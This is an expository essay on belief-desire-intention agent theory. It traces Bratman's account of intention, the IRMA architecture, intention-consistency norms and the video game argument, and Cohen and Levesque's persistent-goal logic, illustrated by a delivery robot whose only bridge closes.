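# Commitment and goal-dropping rules in belief-desire-intention agents

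## Beliefs, desires, goals and intentions

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program, a robot or an idealised person that distinguishes between what it takes to be true, what it wants, and what it has settled on doing. The idea comes from the philosophy of action, specifically Michael Bratman's work in the 1980s on what intentions do for people. Computer scientists soon borrowed it for machines that have to act while the world changes around them. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) describes one such system for air-traffic management, then on trial at Sydney airport. The wind there can shift while the program is still working out a landing sequence.

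A belief-desire-intention agent needs dropping rules, which specify when it may or must give up a goal or an intention. An air traffic agent that never dropped an intention would keep directing aircraft to a closed runway, and if it dropped one at every surprise it would finish nothing. When an agent comes to believe that what it intends is impossible, it should drop the intention, but it is much less obvious that it should also drop the desire. A designer can treat the two differently only if the agent stores them separately.

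### Why intention became a third state

The older account of intention uses only belief and desire. If a woman raises her arm because she wants a cab and believes that raising her arm will signal for one, her intention consists of just that desire and belief. Donald Davidson gave the classic version in 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains that, on his account, a person acts for a reason when she favours actions of a certain kind and believes that what she is doing is of that kind. Decision theory also uses beliefs and desires, but represents them numerically. The agent combines them into an expected utility for each available action and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

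This account does not fit intentions for the future well. Someone can intend to write a book review without having opened the book, so there is not yet an action for the belief and the desire to explain. Davidson himself had come to accept such cases by 1978. Some philosophers answered that an intention for the future is just a more complex combination of beliefs and desires. Bratman, in his 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated it as a distinct state and asked why anyone would need one instead of waiting until the time comes and then doing whatever looks best.

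Bratman gave two main reasons for deciding in advance, which *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) restates briefly. Thinking takes time, and there is often little of it at the moment of action, so it helps to decide some things beforehand. People also have to coordinate, both with others and with themselves at later times. Bratman's example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. He now has to decide how to get to the airport, and his plans limit the options. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet a friend that afternoon. That leaves a cab or a bus, and only then do his ordinary desires and beliefs come in, as he weighs speed and convenience against cost. His intention also lets his wife plan to meet the plane.

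An intention has to be stable, meaning that the agent normally doesn't reconsider it unless something relevant changes. Someone who intends to take a flight on Sunday couldn't plan around it if he reopened the question every hour. An intention can also settle a choice that the agent's desires leave open. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that people sometimes plan on one of several conflicting options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive.

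Sinhababu, in *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, defends the older view that intentions consist of beliefs and desires rather than being a third kind of state. He argues that this view can explain the features of intention that Bratman thought it could not: intentions control conduct, have inertia, and feed into further reasoning. The dispute may not matter much for machines. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, argues that even if every intention were a complex of beliefs and desires, a designer could still have good reason to give it a special role in the program. That seems right for dropping rules, which only need intentions to play a different role from other beliefs and desires. Logicians have taken both approaches. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, define intention in terms of beliefs and goals, while Rao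 and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, treat it as basic.

### The four attitudes

A *belief* is what the agent takes to be true, including what it takes to be possible in the future. It can be false. In a program, a belief can be as simple as the value of a variable or an entry in a database, as Michael Georgeff notes in the panel paper *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency* (Georgeff, Pell and colleagues).

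A *desire* is a state of wanting something. Desires can conflict, and an agent can have a desire that it believes it will never satisfy. In Bratman's example, a man wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. It is not irrational for him to have both desires, but it would be irrational for him to *intend* to do both while knowing this.

A *goal* is a desire that the agent has chosen to pursue. Desires alone are a poor guide to action because they can conflict. Herzig and Lorini (2009), in *Individual and Collective Intentionality*, imagine someone who would like to marry Ann and would also like to marry Beth, and who must choose one before planning can start. An agent's goals must be consistent with each other, and its beliefs limit which goals it can have, though writers disagree about how strictly. In Rao and Georgeff's fairly strict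 1991 version, the agent must believe that it can achieve the goal.

An *intention* is a goal or plan that the agent is committed to carrying out. A committed agent looks for ways to carry out the intention, sets aside options that would interfere with it, and acts when the time comes.

In Book 3 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle distinguishes wishing for something from choosing it. He observes that it makes sense to wish for immortality, but that anyone who claimed to choose something impossible would seem silly. He adds that people choose only what they think their own efforts could bring about, so a spectator can wish for an athlete to win but cannot choose it, even though the athlete may well win. He also holds that wish is more for the end and choice for what leads to it. For example, people wish to be healthy and choose the actions that will make them healthy. All three points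 have close counterparts in the theory of BDI agents.

The terms "desire" and "goal" are easy to confuse in this field because authors use them differently, sometimes even within a single paper. Georgeff writes that desires are more commonly, "though somewhat loosely", called goals. A footnote in Rao and Georgeff's 1995 paper distinguishes the two because an agent may have many desires, and they may be incompatible. However, the logic on the next page requires an agent's desires to be consistent, which makes them goals in the sense defined above. Herzig and Lorini call goals in this sense "choices". To interpret a claim that an agent drops or keeps its "desires", readers first need to know whether those desires are allowed to conflict.

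### The 1988 architecture

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a machine, later called IRMA (Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture). It has four stores: beliefs, desires, a library of recipes for getting things done, and the plans the agent has adopted, which are made up of intentions. These plans are usually partial. An agent may decide to buy a book today without deciding which route to take to the shop or which card to pay with.

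A component called the means-end reasoner proposes ways to fill the gaps in an agent's unfinished plans. If the agent has decided to read a certain book, the reasoner might propose two options, going to the bookstore and going to the library. It can run early or late, but it must run before the agent needs a missing detail to continue. A second component, the opportunity analyzer, responds to changes in the agent's surroundings by proposing options that serve no existing plan but would satisfy a desire or avoid an unexpected threat.

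A compatibility filter then checks each option against the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates over the compatible options, weighing any that compete, and adds the result to its plans as a new intention. Incompatible options normally go no further. All of the saving in effort comes from this filter, so the check must take much less computation than deliberation. Bratman and colleagues suggest, for example, testing only whether two activities overlap in time and place. They accept that such a simple filter may leak, letting through some incompatible options, or clog, blocking some compatible ones.

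With the filter alone, the agent could never respond to a better option that conflicted with its plans. A filter override therefore runs in parallel. It specifies the conditions under which the agent deliberates about an incompatible option anyway, weighing it against the intention it conflicts with. Reconsidering an intention means deliberating again about whether to keep it, so the agent may still decide to keep it.

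The paper illustrates this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Sent to fix a faulty video display, Rosie assumes that the picture tube has burnt out and brings a new one. On arrival, it finds that the contrast is turned off. Turning up the contrast is incompatible with the intention to fix the display by replacing the tube, but it is so much cheaper that reconsidering is clearly worthwhile, and Rosie changes its plan.

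In another version, the old tube can be repaired. Rosie works through a complicated comparison and chooses repair, which is slightly better than replacement, but the improvement is too small to justify the effort of comparing. In yet another, a slightly different spare tube is already there, and Rosie ignores it and fits the one it brought. That can be the right choice even if the spare was a little better, provided that comparing the two would have delayed more important jobs. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious if it reconsiders when an incompatible option comes up and bold if it does not, and either response can be a mistake.

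No override gets every case right. If one triggered deliberation only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, the agent might as well adopt the new option without deliberating. So the designer has to accept that the agent will sometimes deliberate needlessly and sometimes miss a worthwhile change, and decide which error to risk more often. A robot that handles very expensive tubes should probably reconsider whenever a cheaper repair comes up, even though it will sometimes waste time. The 1988 paper gives only examples of this sort, and Cariani notes that it doesn't specify what the override for reopening intentions contains.

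Another early system, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), is a programming environment for agents in changing surroundings, known for its use in fault diagnosis on the space shuttle. In PRS, the programmer decides whether an agent's intentions filter its options.

### Possible worlds

The logics of BDI agents represent beliefs, goals and intentions as sets of possible worlds. A possible world is one complete way that things might be and might go on, and each attitude corresponds to the set of worlds compatible with it. If a robot believes that a bridge is open and has no idea whether it will rain, the bridge is open in every world compatible with its beliefs, but it rains in only some of them. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ is true at world $w$ and time $t$ exactly when $p$ is true at $t$ in every world in $B(w,t)$, the set of worlds the agent considers possible at that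 point. Goals and intentions work the same way, each with its own set. A world is a single line of events in Cohen and Levesque's logic and a tree in Rao and Georgeff's, where the branches are the courses of action still open. Ordinary desires are hard to represent this way because they can conflict. If someone wants to stay in tonight and also wants to go out, no world satisfies both desires, so the set is empty. Every statement is trivially true throughout an empty set, so the person would count as wanting everything. This is presumably one reason why the logics deal in consistent goals, whatever name they give them.

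### The robot and the bridge

The example of a delivery robot shows what a dropping rule has to determine. The robot has to bring a sample to a laboratory across a river. There is only one bridge, and nobody else can deliver the sample.

- At 9:00 the robot wants the sample to reach the laboratory, believes that the bridge is open, and forms the intention to take the sample there.
- At 10:00 it comes to believe that the bridge is closed for good, and hence that the sample will never arrive.
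- At 11:00 it learns that the bridge will reopen after all.

Bratman holds that nobody can rationally intend to do something they believe they cannot do, so the robot's new belief at 10:00 obliges it to reconsider its intention to make the delivery. If beliefs limit goals in the way Rao and Georgeff require, the delivery can no longer be a goal either. The robot can still desire to make the delivery, because people go on wanting things they believe they will never get, and neither Aristotle nor Bratman finds fault with them for it.

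The new belief at 11:00 makes the delivery possible again, but this alone does not restore the intention, because the robot does not intend everything that is possible. Bratman and colleagues describe two ways in which an agent may start deliberating again after it has abandoned a plan. If the plan was a means to a larger end that the agent still intends, the larger plan now has a gap, and the means-end reasoner will look for another way to fill it. This does not help a robot with only one bridge and no larger plan. Otherwise, the agent may still have the desire that led it to adopt the plan, and this desire may prompt new deliberation if an opportunity arises. The reopening of the bridge looks like such an opportunity, but Bratman and colleagues say only that the desire may have this effect, and they list the monitoring of plans under changing beliefs among the procedures still to be designed.

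Georgeff makes a similar point about a traveller who misses a train. She can recover because she remembers where she wanted to go, whereas a conventional program runs each task without any record of why. Georgeff calls what she remembers a goal, which is adequate here because there will be other trains and the destination never looked out of reach. The robot, by contrast, believes between 10:00 and 11:00 that it has no way to get the sample across, so if anything survives the hour to revive the intention, it must be a desire in the strict sense. Herzig and Lorini observe that Cohen and Levesque's logic, which specifies when an agent can drop its goals, does not deal much with desires of that sort. A robot that stored only beliefs, goals and intentions could reach 11:00 with a correct belief about the bridge and no reason to cross it, unless someone gave it the errand again.

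## Bratman's consistency norms

### Consistency

At 10:00 the delivery robot intends to do something it believes it cannot do. Under Bratman's norms, this is a fault of the same kind as intending two incompatible things. In his 1984 paper, Bratman calls an agent's intentions *weakly consistent* if the agent could combine them all into one internally consistent plan. They are *strongly consistent*, relative to the agent's beliefs, if the agent could also carry out that whole plan with all of those beliefs being true.

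In terms of possible worlds, let $I_1,\dots,I_n$ be the sets of worlds in which the agent carries out each of its intentions, and let $B$ be the set of worlds compatible with its beliefs. The intentions are weakly consistent if at least one world lies in all of $I_1,\dots,I_n$. They are strongly consistent if at least one such world also lies in $B$:

$$B\cap I_1\cap\dots\cap I_n\neq\varnothing.$$

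A person who intends to spend all of Friday in Paris and all of Friday in Rome fails the weak test. If she instead intends to catch the three o'clock train and hear a whole lecture, she passes the weak test, because the lecture might be short, but fails the strong test if she believes that the lecture ends at four. Both tests apply to the whole set of intentions at once. A courier with an eight-hour day and three errands of three hours each can do any two of them but not all three, so a program that compared intentions only in pairs would miss the conflict. The compatibility filter in the 1988 architecture approximates the full test with less computation.

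Bratman counts a conditional intention as carried out if its condition never arises. A traveller can therefore consistently intend to take the ferry if the tunnel is shut and to drive through the tunnel if it is open. Strong consistency depends on the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. If a robot sets out for a bridge that it wrongly believes is open, its intentions can still be strongly consistent.

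Bratman justifies the strong test by the role intentions play in coordination, since a good coordinating plan is "a plan for the world I find myself in". Desires don't play this role, so they can conflict harmlessly. A guest at a party can want both to catch the last train and to stay until the end, even though she knows the train leaves before the party ends. If she *intended* both, she might book a taxi from the station and also promise to help with the washing-up, and one of those arrangements would fail.

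Strong consistency rules out a combination of states but does not specify which one the agent should change. The robot at 10:00 could restore consistency by dropping its intention or by deleting its belief that the bridge is closed. Deleting the belief would be wishful thinking, a fault in how the robot forms beliefs. To derive a dropping rule from the norm, a designer has to add that beliefs follow the evidence and that intentions then adjust to the beliefs.

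### Means

Plans may start out incomplete, but Bratman requires an agent to fill them in with sub-plans "at least as extensive as you believe is now required" for doing what it plans. He calls a failure to do so means-end incoherence. When a sub-plan is required depends on when the agent believes it is needed. A traveller who intends to fly on Sunday can leave open on Wednesday how she will get to the airport. If she believes that she needs a cab and that the cab firm requires a day's notice, she can't leave it open past Saturday. Desires are exempt from this norm too. A person can want to see Antarctica for thirty years without planning a trip and not be incoherent.

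The norm needs limits, because an agent doesn't have to intend everything that its plan depends on. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, quotes an example from John Broome. A man intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that he has to wake at six to do it. He doesn't need to intend to wake at six, because his neighbour's donkey wakes him then every morning anyway. Broome's version of the norm therefore requires an agent that intends an end to intend a means if it believes both that the end would fail without the means and that the means would not come about unless the agent intended it.

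Skill creates another exception. Bratman describes a basketball player who intends to take a jump shot and knows that this involves stopping on his left foot. The player doesn't have to intend the stop, since he plans at a level that suits his skills. The same presumably applies to a robot whose motor routines control each turn of the wheels.

An expected side effect is not a means to an end. A marathon runner may believe that the race will wear down her sneakers, but she doesn't look for ways to wear them down, whereas she would look for ways to reach the start by nine. Bratman takes this as a sign that she doesn't intend to wear down her sneakers.

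### Doubt and disbelief

An agent can intend something without being confident that it will happen. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that he is absent-minded, especially once he is on his bike. If he thought about it, he would doubt that he was going to stop. He says of stopping, "I just do not believe I will", but he doesn't believe that he will ride past either. His intention to stop is not irrational. It would be, other things equal, if he believed that he would *not* stop.

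According to the asymmetry thesis, it is a fault for an agent to intend something it believes it won't do, because the intention is then inconsistent with its beliefs. If the agent merely lacks the belief that it will succeed, its beliefs are incomplete, which need not be a fault. Its beliefs must leave open some world in which it does what it intends, but they can also leave open worlds in which it fails.

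Some philosophers, including Paul Grice and Gilbert Harman, reject the tolerant half of the thesis and hold that anyone who intends to do something believes they will do it. Part of their evidence is that it sounds odd to say, "I intend to go to the concert, but I may not go." Bratman thinks the oddness has some other explanation, though he doesn't try to give one in the 1984 paper. He relies on the bookstore case, which seems ordinary enough to put the burden of proof on those who disagree.

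Because of this asymmetry, a program should check for a belief that the action won't happen, but should not require a belief that it will. Suppose that at 9:30 the delivery robot receives a warning that high winds may close the bridge. It no longer believes that it will get across, but it also doesn't believe that it won't, so it can keep its intention. A program that required a belief in success would drop the delivery at 9:30, half an hour before the bridge closed.

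Beliefs can block an intention even when they don't imply that the intended act is impossible. If Bratman came to believe that he would certainly forget the bookstore, his intention to go there would conflict with that belief, even though the shop was open and on his route. The sensible response would be to tape a note to the handlebars so that he could expect to remember. A belief that he could not carry out two intentions together can also block one of them, even when each is feasible alone.

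Bratman says that it is irrational to intend something while believing that one won't do it, but he allows that it may be possible. A designer can make the combination impossible, or let it occur and have the program detect and repair it. The second choice is closer to what Bratman describes.

Long lists of intentions cause a further difficulty, which Sam Shpall has called the calendar paradox. Suppose someone has a hundred intentions for the coming year and a 99 per cent chance of carrying out each one, independently of the others. Her chance of carrying out all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, so she would be sensible to believe that she will fail at something. But her intentions, taken together, are then inconsistent with her beliefs, although none of them looks like a mistake. Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, acknowledges such cases and allows exceptions to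 the norm. A robot with a long job list would need the same allowance, or its belief that something usually goes wrong would count against the whole list.

### The video game

Bratman's best-known use of strong consistency is his argument against what he calls the Simple View, which holds that a person who does something intentionally must intend to do it.

Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player trying to guide a missile into a target in a video game. She is skilled, but the game is hard and she doubts that she will succeed. He then adds a second game of the same kind, which she plays at the same time with her other hand. Finally, he links the two machines. Hitting either target earns a reward, but if she is about to hit both at once, both machines shut down. She knows that she cannot hit both, but she tries for each because this improves her chance of hitting one.

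A made-up example shows why this is sensible. Suppose each attempt would have a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the other, and the machines shut down whenever both would have succeeded. If she tries for one target, her chance of the reward is 30 per cent. If she tries for both, it is $2\times0.3\times0.7$, or 42 per cent, with a 9 per cent chance of a shutdown.

Suppose now that she hits target 1. Bratman's argument runs as follows.

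1. She hits target 1 intentionally. She wanted to hit it, and she did so in the way she was trying to, through her own skill.
2. If the Simple View is true, she therefore intended to hit target 1.
3. Her attitude to target 2 was exactly the same, so she intended to hit that as well.
4. She knew that she could not hit both, so these two intentions were not strongly consistent, and having them was irrational.
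5. But she was not irrational. Giving each game a try was a reasonable strategy.

The Simple View must therefore be false. Bratman concludes that the player intended to hit neither target, although she was aiming at both. She may have intended to *try* to hit each one, to hit each one if she could, or to hit one of the two. He says that hitting target 1 was in the "motivational potential" of her intention, meaning that she could do it intentionally while carrying out that intention. He admits that the term only marks a gap between what people intend and what they do intentionally, and that a full theory would have to explain that gap.

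The player thus has two desires that she knows she cannot both satisfy, and each guides one of her hands. A state can therefore guide action without being an intention.

Bratman considers several ways to defend the Simple View. One is that only intentions for the future have to be consistent, and the player's are about what she is doing now. He answers that she might have planned the games that morning as part of her day, and her intentions would still be part of that plan when she acted on them. Another is that she has such good practical reasons for intending to hit both targets that the inconsistency doesn't matter. He replies that she only has to try for both to have the best chance of the reward, and she can do that without inconsistent intentions.

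A defender might also say that the player intentionally hit *one of the two targets*, and that she intended exactly that. Bratman agrees that this would be right in some similar cases, such as a shot aimed at a pair of targets too close together for the shooter to pick one out. But the player watched target 1, adjusted her aim to it, and stopped trying because she saw that she had hit it.

### Could the player intend both?

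Hugh McCann argued in 1991 that the player does intend to hit each target. She has a settled objective of hitting target 1, works out how to achieve it and acts accordingly, and McCann holds that intending involves nothing more. If he is right, it is sometimes rational to have intentions that one believes to be inconsistent, and the norm must be rejected. Núñez lists two other arguments for the same conclusion. One starts from the premise that nobody can try to do something without intending to do it. The other starts from the Simple View, which Bratman's opponents can keep if they give up strong consistency.

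Bratman anticipates this sort of objection, which extends to intending Elizabeth Anscombe's remark that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". He replies that intentions constrain other plans as well as guiding present action. If the player intended to hit target 1, she would treat target 2 as ruled out and might start planning how to spend the reward for target 1 in particular, but she does neither.

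This dispute is partly about the word "intention". McCann applies it to whatever an agent steadily pursues, while Bratman reserves it for what the agent also builds other plans around. Agents usually do both, but in the video game the player pursues each target without building other plans around hitting it. A program that runs two attempts in parallel needs both kinds of state, whatever its designer calls them. If it treated "hit target 1" as an ordinary intention, its consistency filter would reject the attempt on target 2, and the program would lose the better strategy of trying for both.

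Richard Holton proposes a middle position, in which the player has *partial* intentions to hit each target. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, an intention is partial if it serves some end and the agent has at least one alternative intention for the same end. Someone who has locked herself out might ring a neighbour with a spare key and also call a locksmith, expecting to cancel one when the other arrives. The consistency requirement is weaker for partial intentions than for full ones, which must be consistent with each other.

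Holton's proposal fits the way people hedge, and it lets the player intend, in some sense, to hit each target. It is less clear that it explains why the consistency demand is weaker. As the review states it, the definition requires that the agent not be criticizably irrational in having these attitudes, so it can't also explain why she isn't. Ordinary intentions with more complicated contents may do just as well. The woman on the doorstep can intend to pursue both options until one works. In a program, that would be a single intention with two branches and a stopping rule, and the usual consistency test could stay as it is.

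Under the usual norm, an agent that intends one end must not intend another that it believes to be incompatible with the first. Núñez instead proposes that the agent must not intend the other end if it believes that *intending* it would prevent the first. The player satisfies this revised norm because, although she believes that hitting target 2 would stop her from hitting target 1, she isn't confident in her aim and so doesn't believe that merely intending to hit target 2 would. If target 2 were so easy that she was sure to hit it once she intended to, intending to hit both would sabotage her own attempt on target 1, and the revised norm would forbid it.

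Núñez claims only that people who reject the usual norm because of the video game can accept his, not that the usual norm is false. His norm works well for what an agent pursues, but it seems too weak for planning, which still needs the stricter usual norm. Someone who applies for two jobs in different cities, and doubts that she will get either, could intend to take both without breaking Núñez's norm. If she then made arrangements around each intention, as Bratman expects people to do, she would rent a flat in each city.

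### Why the norms bind

Harman and David Velleman derive the norms on intention from norms on belief. They hold that intending an action is, or at least involves, believing that one will do it. If someone intends to go out tonight and also intends to stay in, she then has contradictory beliefs about what she will do, and we need no separate norm for intentions to explain what is wrong. The same reasoning applies to means. Suppose she intends to reach an island, believes she can do so only by booking the ferry, and knows she won't book it. She then believes that she will reach the island, but her other beliefs imply that she won't.

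The bookstore case is evidence against the premise, although the explanation would be simple if the premise were true. The premise would also make intentions much easier to lose. When the robot hears about high winds at 9:30, it stops believing that it will cross the river. If its intention includes that belief, it loses the intention too.

Bratman's second objection, described in a review of his essay collection *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, is that people can be wrong about their own intentions. The woman who wants to reach the island may think she has decided to book the ferry when she hasn't. Her beliefs are consistent, since she believes that she will book and that she will arrive, but her plan lacks a necessary step, and we would still fault it. This objection has less force for a program that keeps an accurate record of its own intentions, but the bookstore objection applies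 to programs too.

A defender of the derivation could reply that intending involves only partial belief in success, an idea that Alonso (2020) examines in *The Limits of Partial Doxasticism*. Bratman had already found a problem with one version, which requires the agent to believe that it is more likely than not to succeed. Suppose that an agent has a 60 per cent chance of doing one thing and an independent 60 per cent chance of doing another. It can rationally believe that it will probably succeed at each, but its chance of doing both is only 36 per cent. It could therefore rationally intend each action but could not rationally intend to do both. Intentions that can't be combined are of little use for building larger plans.

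Bratman defends the norms on practical grounds. He calls the ability to settle on coordinating plans "a kind of universal means" because it helps with almost any goal, and plans that conflict with each other or with the agent's beliefs coordinate badly. This shows why it is good to be consistent in general, but not yet what is wrong with an inconsistency that happens to do no harm. Niko Kolodny has suggested that insisting on consistency even then would be a concern for "psychic tidiness".

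In 2017 Bratman accepted that the practical benefits are not enough to explain the force of the norms in each particular case. He added that the norms track conditions of self-governance, the conditions under which an agent directs its own life. On this view, if someone intends both to leave her job and to stay in it, there is no clear answer to what she has decided, so she can hardly be acting on her decision. People who care about governing themselves therefore have a reason to be consistent even when a lapse would be harmless. A designer may not need the appeal to self-governance. In 1992, discussing the related question of when to reconsider an intention, Bratman conjectured that general benefits may be the right standard for choosing a machine's architecture.

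Joseph Raz and Kolodny doubt that there is a separate requirement here that needs explaining. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Raz (2005) assumes that the value of an action is what gives people reasons for or against it, which makes it hard to see how merely adopting an end could create a reason to take the means. Someone who intends to poison a well doesn't thereby acquire a reason to buy poison. This is the background to his earlier paper, *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*. Raz still thinks that a person who never gets round to taking the means is not functioning well as an agent. Wallace, in *Comment on Raz*, agrees but argues that this doesn't account for the full significance of the means-end norm.

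Kolodny applies a similar argument to consistency. If a person has two incompatible intentions, her reasons will usually fail to support at least one of them, and that alone is grounds for criticising her. The argument is harder to apply to ties. If a robot needs to recharge and has two equally good stations to choose from, its reasons support going to either, so the only problem is intending to go to both. A defender of Kolodny can reply that the robot also has a reason not to prepare for both, because that would waste time and power. This reply is close to Bratman's practical defence, but it gives a different result when preparing for both wastes nothing, because a sceptic like Kolodny then sees no fault.

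The sceptics would still want the delivery robot to drop its intention at 10:00. Driving to a closed bridge would not help deliver the sample, so the robot has no reason to go, whether or not inconsistency is a fault in itself. But the delivery is as valuable as it was at 9:00, and on this view that is reason enough for the robot to keep wanting it.

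## Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals

Bratman's norms rule out certain combinations of beliefs and intentions, but they do not settle how long an agent should keep an intention that causes no conflict. Cohen and Levesque set out to state exactly when an agent can drop a goal. Their central notion is the *persistent goal*, which an agent does not give up until it believes either that the goal has come true or that it never will. They define an intention as a persistent goal to have acted in a certain way. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, 2005) restates the main parts of their logic before amending it. The formulas below follow that restatement but omit the symbol for the agent.

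### Chosen futures

The logic represents the agent's beliefs and its chosen goals as two sets of possible worlds, $B$ and $G$. As before, $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ means that $p$ is true in every world in $B$, and $\mathrm{GOAL}(p)$ means the same for $G$. If a robot has chosen to get a sample to a laboratory, the sample arrives in every world in $G$.

Neither set is ever empty, so an agent's beliefs are consistent and so are its goals. Cohen and Levesque also impose a condition they call *realism*:

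$$G\subseteq B.$$

Every future compatible with the agent's goals must also be compatible with its beliefs, so the agent can't choose a future that it believes will not happen. A robot that believes it may break down on the way can still limit its goals to futures in which it doesn't.

It follows that $\mathrm{BEL}(p)$ implies $\mathrm{GOAL}(p)$. If the robot is sure that it will rain this afternoon, then it rains in every world in $B$, and therefore in every world in $G$. $\mathrm{GOAL}(\text{rain})$ is then true even though the robot has no interest in rain. $\mathrm{GOAL}$ covers whatever the agent takes as settled as well as what it is pursuing. Alternatives to realism avoid this result but have drawbacks, which the next section examines. Realism matters here because it is the only link between what the agent believes and which goals it has to give up.

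### From "later" to persistence

Write $\Diamond p$ for "$p$ is true now or will be at some time" and $\Box p$ for "$p$ is true from now on". Cohen and Levesque define

$$\mathrm{LATER}(p)\equiv\neg p\wedge\Diamond p,$$

which means that $p$ is false now but will come true. An *achievement goal* is a goal to bring about something that the agent believes is not yet true:

$$\text{A-GOAL}(p)\equiv\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))\wedge\mathrm{BEL}(\neg p).$$

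An agent could have an achievement goal for a minute and then lose it for no reason. To rule this out, Cohen and Levesque use the temporal relation $\mathrm{BEFORE}(r,s)$, which means that if $s$ ever comes true, $r$ comes true earlier or at the same moment. The relation holds trivially if $s$ never comes true.

A persistent goal is then an achievement goal with a "before" clause attached:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{P-GOAL}(p)\equiv\;&\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))\wedge\mathrm{BEL}(\neg p)\\&\wedge\;\mathrm{BEFORE}\big(\mathrm{BEL}(p)\vee\mathrm{BEL}(\Box\neg p),\;\neg\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))\big).\end{aligned}$$

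In words, the agent has chosen that $p$ come true later, believes $p$ is false now, and will not give up this choice before believing either that $p$ is true or that $p$ will never be true.

The belief $\Box\neg p$ is usually called a belief that the goal is "impossible", which is convenient but slightly misleading, because the belief is about what will happen, whoever makes it happen. Suppose the delivery robot had a broken wheel and a colleague that could take the sample instead. It would believe "I cannot deliver this", but not "this will never arrive", so it could not yet drop its persistent goal that the sample arrive. Conversely, a man who could easily phone his brother, but is certain that neither will ever phone the other, believes that they will never speak. That belief is enough to end a persistent goal of speaking to his brother, even though he could phone him. In the bridge example,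 the robot can go from "I cannot deliver this" to "this will never arrive" only because there is one bridge and nobody else to make the delivery.

A delay does not let the robot drop the goal either. If it learned at 10:00 that the bridge would be shut until the evening, it would have to keep the goal. It must also keep the goal after the warning about high winds at 9:30, which makes it doubt that the sample will arrive but does not convince it that the sample never will. Bratman's norms allow the robot to carry on in that state of doubt, whereas Cohen and Levesque's definition requires it to if its goal is persistent.

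The clause has an odd effect on an agent that no longer knows whether it has succeeded. Suppose a woman has a persistent goal that a birthday card reach her sister. Two days after posting it, she believes neither that it has arrived nor that it never will, so she has to keep $\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))$. But $\mathrm{LATER}(p)$ includes $p$ being false now, so she must go on choosing only futures in which the card is still in the post. This is presumably undesirable, and a goal that $p$ be true now or later would avoid it.

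The "before" clause is also about what the agent will do. Two robots might have the same beliefs and chosen futures at 9:00, but one gives up at 9:20 for no reason, while the other carries on until it has a reason to stop. Only the second had a persistent goal at 9:00, though inspecting their beliefs and goals at that moment could not have told them apart. Creel notes that an agent need not be aware of the clause and can therefore be wrong about its own commitments. This is less strange in a specification for designers, which is how Cohen and Levesque intended the theory, than it would be in an account of what people have in mind when they commit themselves. A programmer can't store a persistent goal as a simple flag, but can write a program that never drops a goal too early.

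### Why the agent has to let go

Taken alone, the "before" clause only forbids an agent from dropping its goal too soon. An agent that believed its goal hopeless and pursued it anyway would not violate the clause.

Realism is what makes the agent stop. Suppose first that the agent comes to believe $p$.

1. $p$ is true in every world in $B$.
2. By realism, $p$ is true in every world in $G$.
3. If the agent still had $\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))$, $p$ would be false now in every world in $G$.
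4. $G$ contains at least one world, and $p$ can't be both true and false there. So the agent no longer has $\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))$.

If the agent instead comes to believe that $p$ will never be true, then $\Box\neg p$ holds in every world in $B$, and so in every world in $G$. But $\mathrm{GOAL}(\mathrm{LATER}(p))$ requires $p$ to come true in each world in $G$, which is again a contradiction.

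The "before" clause prevents the agent from dropping the goal before it has one of these two beliefs, and realism prevents it from keeping the goal once it has one. A persistent goal therefore ends, if it ends, exactly when the agent acquires one of the beliefs. This is stricter than Bratman's account, on which the belief makes the intention irrational but the agent may still keep it for a while. Such an agent can't be described in Cohen and Levesque's logic.

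As with Bratman's norm, a designer still has to make the agent's beliefs follow the evidence. A robot that ignored the sign at the bridge could keep its goal without violating any of these conditions.

The case is harder when each goal is feasible but the whole set is not. The courier in the earlier example has an eight-hour day and three errands of three hours each. Suppose she has a persistent goal for each errand, all three have to be done today, and she learns only at breakfast how long they take. She now believes that she can't finish all three, and by realism no chosen future can contain all three, so she must drop at least one goal. But she doesn't believe of any particular errand that it will never be done, so she isn't permitted to drop any of them. The logic therefore implies that at least one of them was never a persistent goal, since she was going to drop it without either of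 the required beliefs. A real courier would just choose which errand to leave for another day. This is one sign that two grounds for dropping a goal are too few, a complaint discussed in a later section.

### The robot from nine to eleven

Let $p$ be "the sample is at the laboratory". At 9:00 the robot considers several futures possible. In some the sample arrives by noon, in others only by evening, and in a few the robot breaks down and the sample never arrives. The robot chooses the futures in which the sample arrives. It also believes that the sample is not there yet, so $p$ is an achievement goal. If the robot won't give up this goal without cause, the goal is also persistent.

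At 10:00 the robot comes to believe that the bridge has closed for good, so the sample does not arrive in any world in $B$. Since $G$ has to lie inside $B$, the sample does not arrive in any chosen future either, and the robot no longer has the goal. It has kept its commitment, because it dropped the goal only when it came to believe the goal was impossible.

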